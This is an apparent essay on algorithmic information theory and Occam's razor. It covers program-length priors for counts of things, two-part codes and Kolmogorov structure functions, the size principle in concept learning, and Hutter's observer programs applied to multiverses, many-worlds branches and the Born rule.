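An arbitrary number such as 17,438,926 takes 36 bits, 25 for its binary digits and 11 for the header. Written out in full, 10^24 would take 95 bits, but a program can store 10 in 11 bits and 24 in 12 bits, then raise 10 to the power of 24. If the instruction to take a power needs fewer than 13 bits, a count of 10^24 neutrinos takes fewer bits to specify than a count of 17,438,926.

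### Which judgements program length recovers

Nolan's main judgement still holds in this code, because a theory with 17,438,926 neutrinos per decay is 32 bits longer than a theory with one, which makes it about four billion times less probable. Large numbers generally lengthen a theory, since most numbers up to N, like most strings, compress very little and so take nearly log2 N bits or more to encode.

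The penalty does not depend on how many sets exist or how many decays occur. In an infinite universe, dividing by the total number of neutrinos would give both theories zero weight, but K(N) still favours one neutrino per decay. Program length also does not favour an early end to the universe, because a program does not have to state how many decays there will be, and stating an end date would usually make the program longer.

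A penalty on program length favours a single planet even more clearly. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, counts two adjustable parameters for Neptune and 166 for a theory with 83 new planets. At 20 bits per parameter, Neptune takes 40 bits and the 83 planets take 3,320. Program length grows in proportion to the number of planets because each needs its own mass and orbit, whereas identical neutrinos need only a single description and a count.

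Whether the explanation Baker finds missing adds any bits to a program depends on the rest of the theory. If the program's general laws would allow neutrinos to appear singly, a rule that they always come in tens takes extra code, and H10 is longer for the reason he gives. But a program might produce neutrinos only in its routine for beta decay. No other routine would release a single neutrino, so the program would need no law to forbid it.

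In Baker's imaginary history, both hypotheses need any such law, so the bits that encode it cancel out. The remaining difference in program length is the 7 extra bits this code needs to state 10 instead of 1, plus any difference in the bits needed to name the two particles. Judged by program length, the preference therefore becomes weaker, as Baker says, but generally doesn't disappear.

Penalising a count N by its program length, K(N), orders the larger numbers differently from Nolan. If quantitative parsimony applies at every size, 17,438,926 neutrinos must be better than 10^24, but program length can favour 10^24. Huemer discusses the argument that the probabilities of infinitely many possible counts must add up to 1, so they must approach zero as the count grows. They may still rise along the way, though Huemer suggests that peaks at particular values would seem arbitrary. K(N) explains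 the peaks, because they occur at numbers with short descriptions.

The same feature explains why many people prefer round numbers. Gregor Mendel's pea experiments gave an average ratio of 2.98 to 1, and he concluded that the true ratio was 3 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether approaches that count adjustable parameters can explain this preference, since both ratios have one parameter. Program length can explain it, because 3 is shorter to state than 2.98. But a rule that favours round numbers will also favour 10^24, despite its size.

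The preference for one neutrino over two is also weak. It is 3 bits in this code, or odds of 8 to 1, and another reference machine could reverse it. Program length does not justify confidence that the number is exactly one, either. With weights of 2^-length, N = 1 receives 1/16 and all larger numbers together receive another 1/16, so one neutrino is the best single guess but has only a one-half chance of being right. Jansson and Tallant likewise do not claim that the smaller hypothesis is generally more probable than all its rivals combined. A physicist who relied on length alone would therefore have been less confident than Pauli and Fermi seem to have been.

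Lewis is partly right by this test. A new kind of thing needs new code, while more things of an existing kind can require no extra code if the laws already imply them. But if a theory's code has to include an arbitrary large number, there is a presumption against the theory.

### When the programs are equally long

Suppose two 200-bit programs predict the same observations, but one generates a thousand times as many galaxies beyond the region we can see. A prior based on program length gives them equal weight. Baker's argument gives no reason to prefer either program if neither leaves more unexplained, and Jansson and Tallant's argument gives none if neither program needs a further hypothesis.

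A defender of counting can still divide a hypothesis's prior by its number of galaxies, which turns even odds into odds of 1,000 to 1. This prior is coherent for finite universes, but the historical cases give it little support. Program length already favours one neutrino and one planet, so their success is no evidence for a separate penalty on number. Better evidence would be repeated cases in which competing theories had equally long programs and the one with fewer things turned out to be true. Avogadro's case doesn't clearly qualify, because the number two is also shorter to state than eight thousand.

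The defender can instead recommend the smaller theory as a working hypothesis without claiming that it is more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Oliver Schulte for this kind of policy. Someone who denies that a certain particle exists until an experiment detects it will change their mind at most once. Someone who assumes that it exists until a million experiments have failed to detect it may change their mind twice, if the particle turns up in the two-millionth. Simon Fitzpatrick has questioned why long-run success should matter for predicting the next experiment. The argument also applies only to things that an experiment could detect. If the additional galaxies will always be out of sight, no observation could change anyone's mind about them, and a defender who still prefers fewer has to treat that preference as basic.

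## How the number of outputs returns as the cost of an address

The history of science gives little support for penalising a generator for how much it prints. Still, the 40-bit program that lists all 100-bit strings seems to have an unearned advantage, since it is 75 bits shorter than the program that prints one arbitrary string from the list. It loses that advantage when somebody uses it to explain a particular string, because the explanation must also include the string's address in the list.

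Suppose the data is a string x of 100 coin flips. The listing program adds nothing to m(x), because it prints 2^100 − 1 other strings, and it adds to M(x) only if x is the first string on the list. To explain x, we need a second program that runs the listing program and selects an item. If it selects by position, it must contain the position, which for most items is a number with about 100 binary digits.

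Relaxing the rule so that a generator predicts x whenever x appears anywhere in its output does not avoid this. The listing program would then predict every 100-bit string with certainty, and these probabilities would add up to 2^100. They may add up to at most 1, because the data can be only one of the strings. A generator that covers N incompatible possibilities can therefore give them an average probability of at most 1/N, which corresponds to log2 N bits, or 100 bits for the list.

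### Describing a set and then a member

A two-part code describes a string by first describing a set that contains it and then identifying the string within the set. Let S be a finite set with |S| members, and let K(S) be the length of the shortest program that lists the members and halts. For every x in S, Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, derive the bound

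K(x) ≤ K(S) + log2|S| + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that depends on neither x nor S. The proof constructs a program for x.

1. The program begins with the shortest program for S, which takes K(S) bits and makes U write out all the members.
2. U sorts the members and counts them. It now knows that a position in the list takes log2|S| bits, rounded up, so the position needs no header to show where it ends.
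3. U reads that many bits and prints the member at that position. The instructions for sorting, counting and looking up have a fixed length, which is the constant.

For the listing program, this gives 40 + 100 = 140 bits plus the fixed instructions, whereas the program that prints x directly has 115. The listing program was 75 bits shorter without the address and is 25 bits longer with it. The 25-bit difference means little, because it depends on the 40 bits we assumed for the listing program. The 115-bit program is also a two-part code. Its 15-bit header gives the length of x, which identifies the set of all 100-bit strings. The other 100 bits give the position of x in that set, because in a list that counts upwards from zero, every string is its own position in binary. Listing all the strings and choosing one is therefore the same explanation as printing one, up to a constant.

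This resolves the puzzle about the 100-bit strings. The full list is simpler than a typical string on it, so we should prefer the listing program when the data is the entire list, some 10^32 bits. Explaining a single string also requires its address in the list, which makes up almost the whole length of the explanation.

Dividing the listing program's weight by its output count, 2^-l(p)/N(p), also gave 2^-140, but as the weight of the whole hypothesis. With addresses, each of the 2^100 items gets a weight of 2^-140, so their weights still sum to the original 2^-40.

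Addresses also work for infinite outputs, which get zero weight if we divide by N(p). If a program prints the natural numbers in order, no fixed index length can cover the whole list, so the addresses have to be self-delimiting. In the code used for the neutrinos, the address of 17,438,926 has 36 bits, so the number gets a small but positive weight. The items cannot all be equally probable, and those with simple positions get the largest weights.

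Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) emphasise in *Algorithmic statistics* that the program for S has to halt. Without this requirement, a program could print the members one by one and never indicate that the list is complete. Let S_k be the set of all strings with complexity at most k. A program containing the number k could list S_k by running every program of up to k bits in parallel, so it would need only slightly more than log2 k bits. S_k has fewer than 2^(k+1) members, so a string's position in the list takes at most k + 1 bits. Every string of complexity k would then have an almost optimal two-part code that uses S_k, although S_k contains no information about the string except its complexity. The halting condition prevents this because no program can determine in general when the last member of S_k has appeared.

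### Members with short addresses

The full index takes log2|S| bits, but some members have a much shorter address. Let K(x|S) be the length of the shortest program that prints x when U can also read the list of S. This is the true address cost of x. It is never more than log2|S| plus a constant, and replacing the index with the shortest address gives a tighter bound:

K(x) ≤ K(S) + K(x|S) + O(1).

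The string of a hundred zeros comes first in the list, so a program can print it by taking the first item. That address might be five bits long, so the string would need about 45 bits in total instead of 140. It would still have a short address if a short program shuffled the list and put the string somewhere in the middle, because "the string without any 1s" would identify it.

Fewer than one in a thousand members of a set S have an address more than ten bits shorter than log2|S|, by the same counting argument that limits how many strings can be compressed. For a typical member x, the length of the shortest address, K(x|S), is therefore close to log2|S|, which is why the output count seems to matter. But the explanation gets longer because of the address, which need not grow with the count. If a program lists all 1,000-bit strings instead of all 100-bit strings, the output count rises by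 a factor of 2^900, but the address of the first item stays the same. An observer's place in a physical universe is also an address, and its length depends on how easily the place can be described. If several items match the data, the address of any one of them is enough.

### Dividing the bits between set and address

A smaller set has a shorter index, but describing the set may take more bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of describing a string by how many 1s it contains and its position among the strings with that many. For a 100-bit string with ten 1s, stating the number ten takes 11 bits in the code used above. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 such strings, so the index takes 44 bits. With the 15-bit header, the total is 70 bits instead of 115. If the string has fifty 1s, stating the number takes 13 bits but shortens the index only from 100 bits to 97,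 so the total rises from 115 bits to 125.

Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom the complexity K is named, proposed a function in the early 1970s that expresses this trade-off for any string. His structure function is

h_x(α) = the smallest log2|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

Kolmogorov's structure function gives the length of the shortest index possible when the description of the set is at most α bits long. Vereshchagin and Shen consider a string whose first half is random and whose second half is all zeros. For example, let x be 100 coin flips followed by 100 zeros. The table leaves out the fixed instructions, and its third row includes 13 bits for the number 60.

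| Set that contains x | Bits for the set | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200-bit strings | 17 | 200 | 217 |
| 200-bit strings that end in 100 zeros | 15 | 100 | 115 |
| Those that also match x in the first 60 flips | 88 | 40 | 128 |
| x alone | 115 | 0 | 115 |

By the two-part bound, the total is at least K(x), up to a constant. If a set reaches this minimum, the shortest program for it is called a sufficient statistic. For a typical sequence of flips, the sets in the second and fourth rows both reach it. The simplest such set gives the minimal sufficient statistic, which *Algorithmic information theory* describes as separating the structure in the data from the remaining randomness. Here the structure is the row of zeros, and the randomness is the 100 flips. The fourth row includes the flips in the description of the set, so it doesn't separate them from the structure.

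When two descriptions have the same total length, Vereshchagin and Shen recommend the one with the larger set, because we can always convert it into a description with a smaller set. We cut the list of members into 2^s equal parts and specify the part that contains x. This moves s bits from the index to the description of the set, and adds a few bits to specify s. The opposite conversion is not always possible. At a given total length, Kolmogorov's theory therefore favours sets with more members, which an output penalty would disfavour.

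Removing members can even make a hypothesis much less probable. Vereshchagin and Shen take the set of all n-bit strings and remove one random string y that is unrelated to x. For n = 100, the new set has 2^100 − 1 members, so the index of x still takes 100 bits, but the program for the set now has to contain y. The two-part description of x grows from a little over 100 bits to more than 200.

The totals in the table use the full index, even though x may have a much shorter address. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the difference, log2|S| − K(x|S), the randomness deficiency of x in S. Their example is a fair coin that comes up 0 on all 100,000 flips. The coin is the true source, but a statistical method that identified it from this data would be bad. The index takes 100,000 bits and the shortest address only a few, so the deficiency is almost 100,000 bits.

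Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that using the full index does no harm if we choose the set well. Among the sets that contain x and take at most α bits to describe, one with the shortest index also has the smallest possible deficiency, apart from terms that grow with the logarithm of the string's length. So if x has a surprisingly short address in S, another simple set fits it better. For the string of 100,000 zeros, that set contains only the string itself.

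Some strings don't divide neatly into structure and randomness. Vereshchagin and Shen describe "antistochastic" strings. The only sets that usefully model such a string are the set of all strings of its length, pieces of that set, and the set containing the string alone. For an antistochastic string with 200 bits and a complexity of 100, the total stays near 200 until the description of the set reaches about 100 bits, then drops suddenly to 100. But random processes almost never produce these strings. A string is badly modelled at level α if no model with a description of at most α bits brings its deficiency down to α. Under m, all such n-bit strings together have a weight of at most 2^-α, up to a factor polynomial in n.

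For ordinary strings, the structure function may reveal too little. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) shows that it is flat for every string that contains little information about which programs halt. Epstein concludes that two-part codes are useful only when the sets are restricted, as they are when statisticians choose the model that gives the shortest description of their data. This limits what we can learn about a string's structure from a sufficient statistic, but it does not affect the two-part bound.

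### The size principle

A probability distribution P can replace the set S. The index then takes −log2 P(x) bits instead of log2|S| bits, and the two are equal if P makes all members of S equally likely. For a fair coin, the 100 bits that locate a string in the list are therefore exactly −log2 of the probability that the fair-coin hypothesis gives the string. In Bayesian terms, the index belongs to the likelihood (the probability of the data given the hypothesis), not the prior.

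Psychologists have studied this factor in experiments on how people learn concepts. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum had eight people play a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a simple rule. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, chosen at random, and estimates how likely the program is to accept each of 30 others.

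Let a hypothesis h be a set of numbers the program might accept, and let |h| be the size of that set. If each example is an independent random draw from h, it has probability 1/|h|, and n examples have probability 1/|h|^n. Tenenbaum calls the resulting preference for smaller sets the size principle.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. There are 50 even numbers in the range and six powers of two, leaving out 1. Murphy (2007), in *Bayesian concept learning*, works out the likelihoods:

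- "powers of two": (1/6)^4, or about 7.7 × 10^-4
- "even numbers": (1/50)^4, or 1.6 × 10^-7

The ratio is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1 in favour of powers of two. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence that all four examples were powers of two. Counting the bits in the addresses gives the same ratio. Locating an example takes log2 50, or about 5.6 bits, among the even numbers, but only log2 6, or about 2.6 bits, among the powers of two. Each example therefore saves about 3 bits, and all four save about 12.2, which corresponds to the same factor.

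The size principle alone would favour sets tailored to the data. "Powers of two except 32" fits the examples and has only five members, which makes its likelihood about twice that of "powers of two". Murphy rules it out with a prior that gives little weight to unnatural concepts. A prior based on program length has the same effect, because the program for the exception has to encode 32, which takes 13 bits in the self-delimiting code, and the higher likelihood from four examples offsets only about one of those bits. Offsetting all 13 would take about fifty examples without a 32, and by then it would be reasonable to suspect that the program rejects 32.

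Tenenbaum's players behaved much as the principle predicts. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After all four examples, they rated almost every number near 1 if it was a power of two and near 0 if it was not. Tenenbaum compared three models with the ratings from the whole experiment, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The full Bayesian model reached 0.91. A model that checked only whether a hypothesis was consistent with the examples, ignoring its size, reached 0.74. A model that used only the smallest consistent hypothesis reached 0.47.

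He found the same order in a task where people learned an invented word from photographs. The number game had only eight players, and the Bayesian model had two free parameters, so the exact values deserve little weight. The experiments are also evidence about how people generalise, which may differ from how an ideal reasoner should. But the likelihood 1/|h|^n follows from the assumption of random draws, not from the experiments.

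### When the examples are not draws from the set

Suppose instead that someone picks numbers at random from 1 to 100, and the program then labels each one "yes" or "no". The probability of picking 16, 8, 2 and 64 in that order is (1/100)^4, whichever rule the program uses. Both "powers of two" and "even numbers" would label all four "yes", so the likelihoods are equal and the factor of 4,800 disappears. It is still a coincidence that all four numbers are powers of two, but that coincidence comes from how the numbers were picked and isn't evidence about the rule. Murphy calls this weak sampling, and random draws from the set itself strong sampling.

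Each number's address in the full range is log2 100, or about 6.6, bits long under every hypothesis. A hypothesis gains nothing from having a smaller set, because nobody used the set to choose the number.

Murphy objects that a learner who ignores size never settles on a rule. Suppose the learner gives equal weight to three hypotheses, "powers of two", "even numbers" and "all numbers". Then 88 has a 2/3 chance of belonging and 87 a 1/3 chance, no matter how many powers of two the learner has already seen. This is a failure if the examples are drawn from the set, but under weak sampling it is the correct response to a run of "yes" labels. The learner can still rule out hypotheses when other numbers are picked. For 6, "even numbers" predicts "yes" and "powers of two" predicts "no". Of the hundred numbers, 44 distinguish the two hypotheses like this, so a few more picks would probably be enough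 to decide between them.

The size of the factor also depends on how the examples are drawn. If the four examples must be different and their order doesn't matter, selecting d = 4 items from a set of m takes log2 of the number of possible selections, in bits, which is the formula *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses. There are 230,300 ways to choose four even numbers and 15 ways to choose four powers of two, so the odds are about 15,000 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1.

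A program that selects an item from a longer list contains a similar assumption about how the item is chosen. If it reads 100 random bits as a position, every string on the list is equally likely, and a typical string takes all 100 bits to specify. If the experimenter always reports the first item, a short program that outputs the first item predicts the data with certainty, however long the list is.

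Dividing a generator's prior weight by its output count is therefore hard to justify as an addition to the likelihood. With n random draws from N outputs, the likelihood already contains the factor 1/N^n. Another factor of 1/N in the prior makes this 1/N^(n+1), as if the learner had seen one more example. If the data did not come from random draws, the prior still penalises the generator as if one random draw had been made.

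## Locating an observer in a large universe

Addresses matter in the same way when the items on the list are whole universes. Schmidhuber pointed out in 1997 that a program for all computable universes can be much shorter than a program for one arbitrary universe, because most histories, like most strings, have no short program.

A program that computes every universe has to switch between the programs it runs, because if it ran each one to completion, it would get stuck on the first that never stops. Under Schmidhuber's schedule, program k carries out its nth instruction at step 2^(k-1) × (2n − 1). The first program runs at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, the second at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on, and the third at steps 4, 12, 20 and so on. Every instruction of every program has its own step, so every state of every computable universe eventually appears. The code needs only a way to list programs,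 an interpreter to run them and this schedule, so its length is fixed.

The saving is largest for universes with random events. If the laws of physics give only probabilities for the next state, a program for our universe alone must also contain the results that actually occurred. The program for all universes doesn't need to contain them, because it computes a separate history for every possible series of results. Schmidhuber describes the many worlds of quantum mechanics as a by-product of this computation. In his view, different programs print the same states for a while and then print different ones, so nothing really splits.

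He finds this picture simpler and therefore more attractive. But when he asks whether our own universe will stay regular, he applies the universal prior to the individual programs whose output begins with our history, and concludes that our universe's program is probably short. He does not use the length of the program for all universes.

### A universe that contains everything

Hutter describes an even simpler way to generate everything, which is to write the natural numbers in binary and join them together. The numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and 111 become 11011100101110111, and so on. The decimal version is known as Champernowne's number. Every finite string of bits appears somewhere in the sequence. If our universe has a finite history, we can encode it as a string u, like a detailed three-dimensional film that runs from the big bang to the end. The sequence contains u, so a program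 that only counts generates a perfect description of our universe.

Nobody could use a list of all binary numbers to predict anything. In Hutter's small example, if we knew that we were at the centre of the universe 001011011, we could predict that we would see 0010 on the left and 1011 on the right. But to know this we would already need to know the string, because a universe u, read as a binary number, is the uth number on the list, so its position is u itself.

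Counting digits instead of numbers makes the address slightly longer. The 100-digit binary numbers begin about 2^106 digits into the sequence, so the position of one of them takes 106 or 107 bits. The same string may appear earlier, where the end of one number runs into the start of the next, but there are too few short addresses for this to shorten most strings' addresses by much.

Choosing a position at random does not help either. Every string of n bits appears in the sequence with the same frequency, 2^-n, so any history is followed by a 0 as often as by a 1. An observer at a random position should therefore give each value of the next bit a probability of one half, even after seeing a million zeros.

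Hutter stresses that this problem also arises without a multiverse, since we could read the sequence as one enormous universe in which everything happens somewhere. More respectable theories share the problem to a lesser degree. Lee Smolin proposed that black holes produce new universes with different properties. This explains why a universe like ours exists, but predicts little until we specify which universe is ours. String theory requires us to choose how its extra dimensions are curled up. If there were 10^500 ways to curl them up, specifying one could take up to 1,661 bits.

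### Adding a program for the observer

Hutter's solution is to include the observer in the theory. A complete theory has two programs. The universe program q generates a universe, and the observer program s reads that universe and extracts one observer's data. He uses a video camera as the observer, to avoid arguments about human minds. The program s must then encode where the camera is, which way it points and what it can record. Among the pairs that reproduce all observations so far, he recommends the one with the smallest value of

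Length(q) + Length(s).

We forecast by letting the chosen pair keep running. The rule is the two-part code for a set and a member, with a universe in place of the set.

Hutter applies it to the astronomical tables available in 1600. The Sun-centred theory has a shorter q, but its s is longer because s must convert the planets' positions into what someone on Earth would see. If both theories fitted the tables perfectly, we should prefer the Sun-centred one only if it saves more bits in q than it adds in s. When a theory gets some observations wrong, we also add the length of a table of corrections, which counts further against the Earth-centred theory.

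The program for all universes is not excluded by this rule, and Hutter shows that it does almost as well as any ordinary theory:

1. Take an ordinary complete theory with programs q and s.
2. Let q* be the program for all universes. Its output is a grid with one row for each program, which it reads diagonally so that everything fits into a single string.
3. Write a new observer program that consists of a short routine r followed by q and s. The routine uses q to find the right row, collects the bits of that universe and hands them to s.
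4. The new theory has length Length(q*) + Length(r) + Length(q) + Length(s). Since q* and r are fixed, it exceeds the ordinary theory by a constant.

The bits that Schmidhuber saved in the universe program therefore reappear in the observer program. Hutter calls the program for all universes by itself a theory of nothing, but thinks it becomes a good theory when we add an ordinary theory to it. He also considers it safer, because it remains true if a particular theory of physics fails, as long as our universe is computable. This safety has little practical value, since we still need to know which other program to use.

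A weakness of the rule is that it hardly constrains how the bits are divided between q and s. An observer program can perform any computation, so it could ignore the universe it receives and generate the observations from its own copy of q. This adds only a constant to the total.

The same trick shortens the theory of the Champernowne universe. Hutter rates it as the longest complete theory because he assumes that the address is u written out in full. If u has a short program, s can contain that program and use it to calculate the position. The total is then only a constant longer than the ordinary theory, but the counting program contributes nothing. Which pair is shortest may depend on a few dozen bits, and a different reference machine could reverse the order. The rule is therefore a better guide to what we will observe than to what exists. Hutter tentatively suggests that a non-trivial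 q in the best pair might be evidence for an objective world.

### How long the address is

Hutter estimates that an observer's address in the universe astronomers describe is 111 bits long. There are about 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each. The Sun is at least a third-generation star, so he multiplies by three to include the stars that have already died. If we sort all 3 × 10^22 stars by formation date, specifying the Sun's place in the list takes about 75 bits. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33.

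Describing the physics takes many more bits. Hutter guesses that the standard model of particle physics together with gravity fits on three pages of formal logic: one for the equations and some twenty constants, one for the meaning of the symbols, and one for the underlying mathematics. A program that simulates the universe might need ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). The 111-bit address is less than a thousandth of this. He suspects that the shortest program is only a tenth as long, but the address would still be less than one per cent of it.

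These are rough guesses, but a universe with a million times as many stars would add only 20 bits to the address. About 37 of the 75 bits specify our galaxy. Dividing a theory's weight by the number of galaxies, 10^11, gives the same penalty, but the address justifies it because those bits specify where we are.

The 111 bits do not count the code that recognises stars, planets and people in the raw data and sorts them. Hutter says that coordinates are an alternative but need somewhat more bits. The visible universe is about 9 × 10^26 metres across and 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so giving a place to the nearest metre and a time to the nearest second takes about 330 bits. Most of the extra bits distinguish positions in empty space. The observer program must still contain code that turns the matter at that position into sensory data.

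If observers are spread evenly, the length of the coordinates needed to locate one grows with the number of observers just as the length of an index does. A commenter on *The Presumptuous Philosopher, self-locating information* points out that three more bits, one for each dimension, cover eight times the volume and so eight times as many observers. An index for eight times as many observers also needs three more bits. The post's author agrees that log2 n bits is only a minimum for locating one of n observers, and that real programs will generally need more.

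Leuenberger's *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2017) replaces the camera's data with states of a whole brain. He argues that sensory signals are not enough, because damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. A brain's memory capacity is at least petabytes (millions of billions of bytes), and a randomly assembled brain state would take about that much information to describe. A brain state that really occurred can have a far shorter description, consisting of the laws of physics and directions for finding the state. This assumes, as Leuenberger does for simplicity, that physics is deterministic.

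### Quantum measurements

If physics is not deterministic, the description must also include the results of random events. In quantum mechanics, a wave function assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each possible configuration of a system. Schrödinger's equation determines how the amplitudes change, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result as the squared magnitude of its amplitude. In a collapse theory, a measurement leaves only one of the possible results, whereas in many-worlds they all occur, in separate branches.

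For probabilistic theories, Hutter adds −log2 P bits to the lengths of the two programs, where P is the probability the theory assigns to the observations. He illustrates this with the first 28 binary digits of π. A fair-coin theory is very short but needs 28 more bits to specify the digits. A program that computes π is longer but needs no extra bits, so its total length is smaller once there are enough digits. Schmidhuber thinks quantum randomness may also come from a short program that nobody has found, and finding it would make our theories much shorter.

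Suppose it does not, and a physicist performs 1,000 measurements, each with a common result of probability 0.9 and a rare result of probability 0.1. A typical record has 900 common results and 100 rare ones. A common result takes −log2 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits to specify, and a rare one takes −log2 0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits. In a collapse theory, the record therefore takes about 137 + 332 = 469 bits.

In a many-worlds theory, all 2^1000 possible records occur, so the observer program has to specify which branch contains our record. If branches with larger Born probabilities get shorter addresses, a branch with probability P has an address of about −log2 P bits. This is the same expression as for the collapse theory, so our branch's address also takes 469 bits. If every branch counts equally, each address takes 1,000 bits.

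| How the theory specifies the record | Bits |
|---|---|
| Collapse, with Born probabilities | 469 |
| Many worlds, with addresses based on the Born rule | 469 |
| Many worlds, with equally long addresses | 1,000 |
| Many worlds, with the number of rare results stated first | 479, plus fixed instructions |

When both theories include the Born rule, many-worlds is not penalised for its vast number of branches. It also gains no advantage, because the address that locates the observer now contains the noise that Schmidhuber's program could leave out.

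Counting branches equally also conflicts with the evidence. Only about 2^464 of the 2^1000 branches have exactly 100 rare results, and most have around 500. A physicist who gave every branch the same probability would have to treat the observed count of 100 as a coincidence with a probability of about one in 2^536.

The last row of the table shows that a more efficient address avoids most of the extra bits. The observer program can use 14 bits to state that there were 100 rare results, then 465 bits to pick out the record among the records with that many. Hutter's rule selects the shortest observer program, so it would never use a plain index of 1,000 bits. But the program has to state the number again for each experiment with different odds, which takes about 10 bits more than using the Born rule. The Born rule calculates all of these odds from the wave function, so if its code took 200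 bits, including it would make the theory shorter after about twenty such experiments.

### Coding the Born rule

The comparison so far assumes that a many-worlds theory may use Born probabilities in its addresses. But a list of branches provides no reason to give some of them shorter addresses than others. *Born rule?* (Alex A, 2015) quotes Yudkowsky as writing that if we just counted observers, we would expect 50/50 odds in every experiment with two possible results. *The Born Probabilities* calls the role of the squared amplitudes an open problem for many-worlds. The Born weights therefore have to appear somewhere in the code, so a defender of many-worlds cannot treat Schrödinger's equation as the whole theory.

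But a collapse theory needs the same code, because it uses the Born rule to choose the result of each measurement. If both theories contain the rule, its length cancels out.

The rule is also likely to be short, because Schrödinger's equation keeps the sum of the squared amplitudes constant. If it turns amplitudes of 1 and 0 into two amplitudes of about 0.707, the squares still add up to 1, but the amplitudes add up to 1.41. Probabilities proportional to the unsquared magnitudes would therefore need a new correction factor as the wave function changed. A commenter on *I'm still mystified by the Born rule* explains that for any power other than two, only trivial changes, such as reordering the amplitudes, preserve the sum.

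Aaronson, in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, thinks this largely settles why probabilities follow the Born rule. Craig Gidney similarly argues that every physical theory needs some link between its symbols and what we should expect to see, and that the other postulates of quantum mechanics make the form of this link fairly clear, though he admits this is a subjective judgement. Their argument makes the Born rule a natural choice among rules that use amplitudes. The observed frequencies, not this argument, exclude equal counting, which ignores amplitudes.

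Others have tried to derive the rule from many-worlds itself. Gidney cites David Deutsch, who argued that rational agents inside a quantum system have to use it. If such a derivation worked, and a program could use it without extra code, many-worlds would not need to state the rule separately and its program would be shorter. Randall, in *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability*, judges the existing attempts unsuccessful or only partly successful, and suggests that Solomonoff's approach to probability could clarify what is wrong with them. Michael Ridley also rejects several recent attempts to explain the numerical values of many-worlds probabilities.

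*Quantum Probability as an Application* (2016) questions why anyone wants a justification that does not mention the wave function. Many-worlds takes the wave function to be what exists, so it seems odd to insist on some other measure. The paper suggests that people want probabilities to work like drawing marbles from a bag, where each marble counts once, but amplitudes don't work that way.

The preference for counting copies equally is strongest when the copies are ordinary physical objects. *I'm still mystified by the Born rule* describes a case in which you know you are one of 2^2,000,000 computer simulations of your life, one for each possible series of two million coin flips. You have seen a million flips, two-thirds of them heads. Exactly half of the simulations that share your past will see heads next, so it seems you should expect a fair coin.

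Hutter's rule gives a different answer because an observer program can state the proportion of heads first, which reduces the address for the million flips from 1,000,000 bits to about 918,000. The shortest description therefore treats the coin as biased and predicts heads with a probability of about two-thirds. Anyone who is sure that the copies should count equally has a reason to reject the rule here. The post's author suspects that this intuition is misleading and that quantum mechanics is not a comparable case, but leaves the question open.

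The observer program is also hard to write in practice. *I'm still mystified by the Born rule* explains that a wave function, the Born rule and an address do not yet produce a stream of observations. The Born rule lets us draw one configuration at random and read off what an eye at a certain place would see. If we draw again for the next moment, we may land in an unrelated branch, and the observer would jump between histories. If we instead continue from the exact configuration we drew, fixing every particle's position makes the momenta random, and the predictions fail. The program needs a further rule that connects each observation to the observer's past. The post suggests selecting configurations from which one can easily read the remembered history, and a commenter suggests fixing only the state of the eye.

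*Demystifying Born's rule* argues that this removes any simplicity advantage many-worlds has over pilot-wave theory, in which particles always have definite positions and the wave function guides them. Many-worlds has to select a configuration anyway before anyone can use it for inference, and it must also assume the Born rule. Pilot-wave theory also needs the 469 bits, because its particles move deterministically and so the information about the results has to be in their starting positions. If the Born rule gives the probabilities of those positions, specifying them precisely enough to fix the record takes at least 469 bits.

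A collapse theory needs code that determines when a collapse happens, and many-worlds needs code that follows an observer through the branches. We therefore cannot say which theory has the shorter program until somebody writes both.

Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, agrees that the additional worlds do not violate Occam's razor, because they follow from applying Schrödinger's equation to everything. But he thinks the case for them is much more fragile than the case for a Sun-centred solar system. Physicists have proposed an experiment to test whether an object can be in a superposition of two states with measurably different gravitational fields. If the expected interference failed to appear because of a real collapse, physics would no longer imply the other worlds. Aaronson expects the experiment to confirm quantum mechanics, but gives only even odds that the theory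 holds up to the scale of everyday objects and the gravity of the whole universe. If the theory fails there, many-worlds makes false predictions, and the evidence from enough repetitions of the experiment would outweigh any difference in program length.

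## When several observers see the same data

Hutter's rule for locating an observer picks out one camera or one brain. A large universe may contain several observers with identical data, and none of them can tell which one they are. A program that extracts the data from any of them produces the correct output, so each observer's address adds weight to the hypothesis.

Suppose that a hypothesis h describes a world with N observers, of whom n have exactly your data. The output count is now N. If the observer at address a has weight w(a), the weight of the hypothesis given your data is

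2^-K(h) × Σ w(a), summed over the n matching observers.

The factor 2^-K(h) depends only on the length of the generator. Three rules for w are in use:

- Equal addresses: every observer gets 1/N, so the sum is n/N.
- Universal addresses: an observer gets 2^-K(a|h), where K(a|h) is the length of the shortest program that finds the address when U can read the whole world.
- Self-indication: every observer gets 1, so the sum is n.

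Dai (1998) compared all three in a mailing-list message, *possibilities for I and Q*. Gunter (2019) derives a general formula of this kind in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* and knows of no published theory about observers that doesn't fit it, so the disagreement is about w.

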